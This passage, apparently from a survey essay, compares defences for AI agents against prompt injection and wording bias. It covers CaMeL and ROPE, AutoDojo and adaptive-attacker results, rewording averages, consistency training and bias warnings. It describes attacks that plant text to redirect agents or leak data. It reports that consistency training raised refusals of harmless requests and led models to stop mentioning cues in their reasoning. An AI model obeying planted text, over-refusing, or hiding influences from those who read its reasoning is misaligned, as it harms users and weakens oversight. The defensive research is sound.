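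Irrelevant content in extra fields can also influence a reader. Boix-Adsera and Tessler shifted models' answers using JSON records that contained no free text. A format therefore protects the reader best if it contains only the fields needed for the decision. An optional notes field would remove much of that protection.

### Limits on where a tool's arguments come from

If an agent has to read free text, its builder can still restrict what the agent does afterwards. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design for this called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which combines CaMeL with formal checks, describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a report to a colleague whose address is in a shared document.

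1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the address and sends the report to it.
2. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads the document and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before the email goes out, a policy examines the tool call, its arguments and those records, and allows or denies the call.

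Planted text in the document can't change the program, because the privileged model never reads the document. But separating the two models doesn't stop the text from supplying a false address, so CaMeL also needs the records and the policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts an agent's general permissions. If the sandbox permits email, an attacker can still send out private data in a plausible message. The paper also criticizes CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

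*ROPE* (2026) has a narrower rule. It traces each sensitive argument to its origin and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user. A better-worded attack is no more likely to get a forbidden value past a correct policy in either design, because neither detects attacks by their wording.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs with filters that remove suspicious text. Each of its 389 test cases paired an attacker's goal with one of 57 agent tasks involving banking, travel or Slack messages. The tests used one fixed attack and one *adaptive attacker*, a model that revised its text over six rounds. Its only information was the general types of defence and how often each attempt had worked. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini.

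| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

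PIGuard appeared to stop every attack until the attacker adapted to it. It also removed so much harmless text that the agent completed 25 tasks instead of 38. The adaptive attacker sometimes did worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required it to write something new. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so the higher figure in each row is more relevant.

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 15 tasks with it. The newer GPT-5.4-mini completed 44 tasks without a defence, 38 with ROPE and 30 with CaMeL. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.7% of cases against the undefended model and 1.8% with either design. Both designs therefore help less when the model already resists most attacks, but they still considerably reduce the number of tasks it completes.

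CaMeL also needs policies written for each set of tools, so Ma and colleagues did not run it on a second, more open-ended benchmark. They cite an earlier evaluation on that benchmark in which no attack succeeded and the agent completed no tasks. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence. Four of the six *AutoDojo* researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

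Neither design does much to stop a summary's tone from influencing the second agent. Like a guard that checks actions, the policy checks the same restart call whether the summary is urgent or neutral, and the database name comes from the same source in both cases. A policy that denied every restart based on a summary would stop the influence but would also leave the second agent with nothing to decide.

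Attackers benefit when a user lets outside text decide what an agent does, for instance by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded against PIGuard in 13 of 24 such cases (54%), compared with 17% of cases where the user specified the action and all its details. Ma and colleagues explain that an attack doesn't have to look like an instruction when the agent is already taking its instructions from the text. The attacker succeeded against ROPE in 2 of the 24 cases. These cases come from only four tasks, so the comparison is rough.

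### Tests against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who had more computing power and often knew more about the defence. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 people. None of the defences withstood them, and most failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

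The adaptive attacker in *AutoDojo* got past PIGuard in 28.0% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, while Nasr and colleagues reached 71%. The models and methods differed, but the gap is a reason to treat the results of a six-round attack as minimum estimates. The same caution applies to CaMeL's result of zero. CaMeL's mechanism is a stronger argument for it, because a policy that checks where a value came from doesn't have to recognise hostile text.

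The 12 defences relied on special prompts, extra training, detectors or hidden tests. None restricted where a tool's arguments could come from, so the study is not evidence against CaMeL or ROPE. It does count against training a model on a fixed collection of attacks. One model trained this way allowed 2% of the standard attacks in a benchmark, but an adaptive search raised that to 96%.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, also found that a check in ordinary program code outlasted defences that relied on a model. Their attacker tried to extract three secrets from a model's standing instructions, and all the model-based defences broke within 300 rounds. The code check, which blocked any reply containing text from those instructions, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

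That perfect result is limited evidence, because the scoring counted only exact copies of the secrets, the chatbot's name or long phrases, which the program was built to block. Both the program and the scoring would have missed a reply that encoded a secret. Deep and colleagues include employees of Swept AI and recommend its product for verifying such defences.

### Averaging over several rewordings

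A single paraphrase replaces the sender's wording with another wording, which also affects the reader. To reduce that effect, a pipeline can make several rewordings, give each to the reader separately and average the log-odds of the answers. If the facts alone would give log-odds of ℓ₀, the average over *k* rewordings is

$$\bar{\ell} = \ell_0 + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

where *b* is a bias that all the rewordings share and *e*ᵢ is the random effect of rewording *i*.

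In this invented example, the facts of an incident justify a 20% probability of a restart, or −1.39 in log-odds. The sender wrote an urgent summary, and the rewriter kept enough of the urgency to add 0.5 to the log-odds every time.

| Rewording | Random effect | Log-odds of restart | Probability of restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.49 | 0.18 |
| 3 | +0.3 | −0.59 | 0.36 |
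| 4 | −0.6 | −1.49 | 0.18 |
| Average log-odds | 0 | −0.89 | 0.29 |

The random effects cancel exactly here because the example was chosen that way. In practice, the standard deviation of their average falls with the square root of *k*. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias, so the agent ends up at 0.29 instead of 0.20, and adding more rewordings would not bring it closer. Averaging would not remove a false claim in the summary either.

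Four rewordings take eight model calls instead of one, four to write them and four to read them. The number of calls rises quickly if the operator wants precision. If the random effects have a standard deviation of 0.6, reducing it to 0.1 by averaging takes 36 rewordings and 72 calls.

An operator who can't see a model's log-odds might take a majority vote across rewordings instead. Voting can magnify a bias the rewordings share when a decision is close. Suppose the agent would restart after 45% of rewordings without the bias and 57% with it. If 15 rewordings each produce one independent vote, the majority favours a restart 35% of the time without the bias and 71% of the time with it. The bias therefore raises the chance of a restart by 36 percentage points under voting, compared with 12 for a single rewording.

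An operator who knows the direction of a bias can do better by including the opposite wording. If gain wording raises the log-odds as much as loss wording lowers them, averaging one reading of each cancels the effect with only two readings. Lim and colleagues apply a related idea by having a model consider the opposite framing before it revises its answer. Each added stage of their method made answers more consistent but required another round of inference. This approach works for gains and losses because they have clear opposites, but it doesn't extend to something like a story about a walk, which has none.

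### Training a model to ignore a cue

Averaging leaves the reader unchanged and has to be repeated for every message. *Consistency training* instead changes the model so that it gives similar answers with and without some cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Both start with pairs of prompts, one clean and one with added text. The added text might be a user's preference for a wrong answer or a *jailbreak*, which is text meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse.

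In *bias-augmented consistency training*, researchers train the model to answer the prompt with the added text the same way it answered the clean prompt. In *activation consistency training*, they train the model's internal activations to match those from the clean prompt over the text that both prompts share at the end. Neither method needs human-written correct answers, but both rely on the model behaving well on the clean prompt.

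Both reduced sycophancy about equally, but their effects on jailbreaks differed. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| On activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| On answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| On both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

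On one of the collections of harmful requests, training on answers cut the jailbreak success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse substantially more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues tested only 191 harmless requests and chose them to be difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer unnecessary refusals. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the problem.

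They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. This risk is greater for tone than for jailbreaks. Someone has to decide which differences between two prompts are irrelevant, and training then teaches the model to ignore them. If a company trained its agent to treat urgent and neutral versions of an incident summary as equivalent, the agent would respond more consistently but would also lose any evidence the tone contained.

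Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, also found that a model trained to repeat its clean answer learns not to mention the cue, since the clean answer never does. In their tests, when answers switched towards a cue, models trained this way were less likely to mention it. Someone who reads a model's reasoning to find out what influenced it would then be misled.

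Their alternative trains only on how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model chooses the answer suggested by a cue in 40% of responses when the cue is present and 5% when it is absent. Each response to the prompt with the cue receives the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where *p* is 0.40, *p*₍ref₎ is 0.05 and *T* is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns 0.14. Mentioning the cue has no direct effect on the reward.

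Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B on one cue, an argument for a wrong option, and then tested them on five others. The old and new methods reduced the influence of the unfamiliar cues equally for Llama, but only the new method reduced it on average for GPT-OSS. The new method largely preserved the models' tendency to mention unfamiliar cues, though GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. The new method needed 64 questions instead of 2,048, but the researchers had to generate 256 responses to each question.

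The test questions were so hard that no model answered more than 18% of them correctly. The models were probably guessing often, and some switches towards the suggested answer would have happened by chance. The results are therefore better evidence about differences between training methods than about how strongly a cue influences a model when it knows the answer.

The rate-matching method has an advantage for ordinary paraphrases, where no version is clean, because it can pull the rate for every wording towards their average. This would make the answers consistent without making them correct, and the other methods have the same limitation. Imran and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani that found consistency training can make existing misalignment worse.

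Neither study searched for combinations of wordings that still steer the trained model. Under the additive law, shrinking each effect would help but might not be enough. Suppose training halved the effect of each wording choice in the 20-sentence message, from 0.35 to 0.175. The aligned choices would then raise the log-odds of "yes" by 3.5 instead of 7. The probability of "yes" would still rise from 6% to 68%, compared with 98.6% before training.

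### Warning the model about bias

The easiest method is to tell the model about the bias and ask it to resist. *AI Bias Warnings* (2026), a report on the public relations news site Everything-PR, describes a test of this by Zaynab Shahid of the National University of Sciences and Technology in Islamabad. In the paper *Cognitive Mirrors* (October 2026), Shahid asked the models each question plainly and again after a short text that named and defined the bias.

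Gain wording raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without the warning and 54 points with it. The warning may have helped slightly with *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Estimates made after seeing a high number were 1.9 times as large as those made after a low one without the warning, and 1.6 times as large with it, but the difference could be due to chance. The results come from three open models and ten scenarios for each bias, so they can't rule out a modest benefit.

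Earlier work is more encouraging. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) found that the AwaRe prompting method reduced the effects of six biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while another method did little. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 220 decision scenarios. More detailed prompts reduced most of the eight biases by up to 14.9%, but made one worse by up to 8.8%. A prompt's effect therefore seems to depend on the bias and the prompt's content, so a builder would have to test a warning on the particular model and decision.

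Another problem with a general warning is that the model receives only one version of the question, so it has to estimate how the other version would have changed its answer, and by how much. Lim and colleagues' method makes the model consider that other version, which may be why it worked better, though they tested it on stereotypes rather than gains and losses.

### What each method removes, keeps and costs

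| Method | Removes | Keeps | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical form | All differences of wording between messages with the same route | False fields and the sender's choice of route | Any fact that has no field |
| Limits on tool arguments | Tool calls that use values from forbidden sources | The effect of tone on a permitted action | Some legitimate tasks, and the work of writing policies |
| Averaging over rewordings | Random effects of wording, gradually | Claims, and any tone or bias the rewordings share | Two model calls for each rewording |
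| Consistency training | Much of the response to cues like those in training | Other cues, and sometimes influence that the model no longer mentions | Training, more refusals of harmless requests and possibly useful cues |
| Bias warning | Almost none of the framing effect in Shahid's test | Most of the influence | A few extra sentences in the prompt |
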